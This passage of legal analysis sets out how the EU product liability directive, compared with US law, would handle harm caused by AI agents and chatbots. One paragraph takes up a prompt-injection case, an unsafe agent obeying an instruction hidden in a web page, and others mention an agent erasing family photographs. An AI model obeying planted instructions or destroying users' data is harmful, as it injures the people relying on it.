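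For software that acts, the directive helps victims much more than American law does. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the claimant does not have to propose a better design. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect, so the developer of the cleaning agent would have good reason to keep its logs. The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut each presumption, and it can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science at the time.

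The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data were also used privately. For example, a family could claim for photographs erased by an AI agent, but a firm could not claim for lost customer records. The directive does not cover damage to a person's reputation by a chatbot, and it covers fewer kinds of harm than the AI LEAD Act would.

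It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for any defects it introduces. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to pass the cost of liability back to a small software supplier. These rules address much of the worry about volunteers while still allowing victims of commercial products to be compensated.

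The White House and the EU differ most clearly on third parties. If a stranger hides an instruction in a web page and an unsafe agent obeys it, the directive does not let the agent's maker pay the victim less because the stranger contributed to the harm. Separate EU rules cover hosts of other people's words. They protect a service only until it knows that material is illegal and fails to act, which is the notice rule that *Zeran* rejected.

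The directive will not cover software already on sale before it applies. That cut-off is hard to apply to chatbots because their developers change them constantly. A court would have to decide whether an update was a "substantial modification", which can mean that it changed the product's original purpose and created a new hazard.
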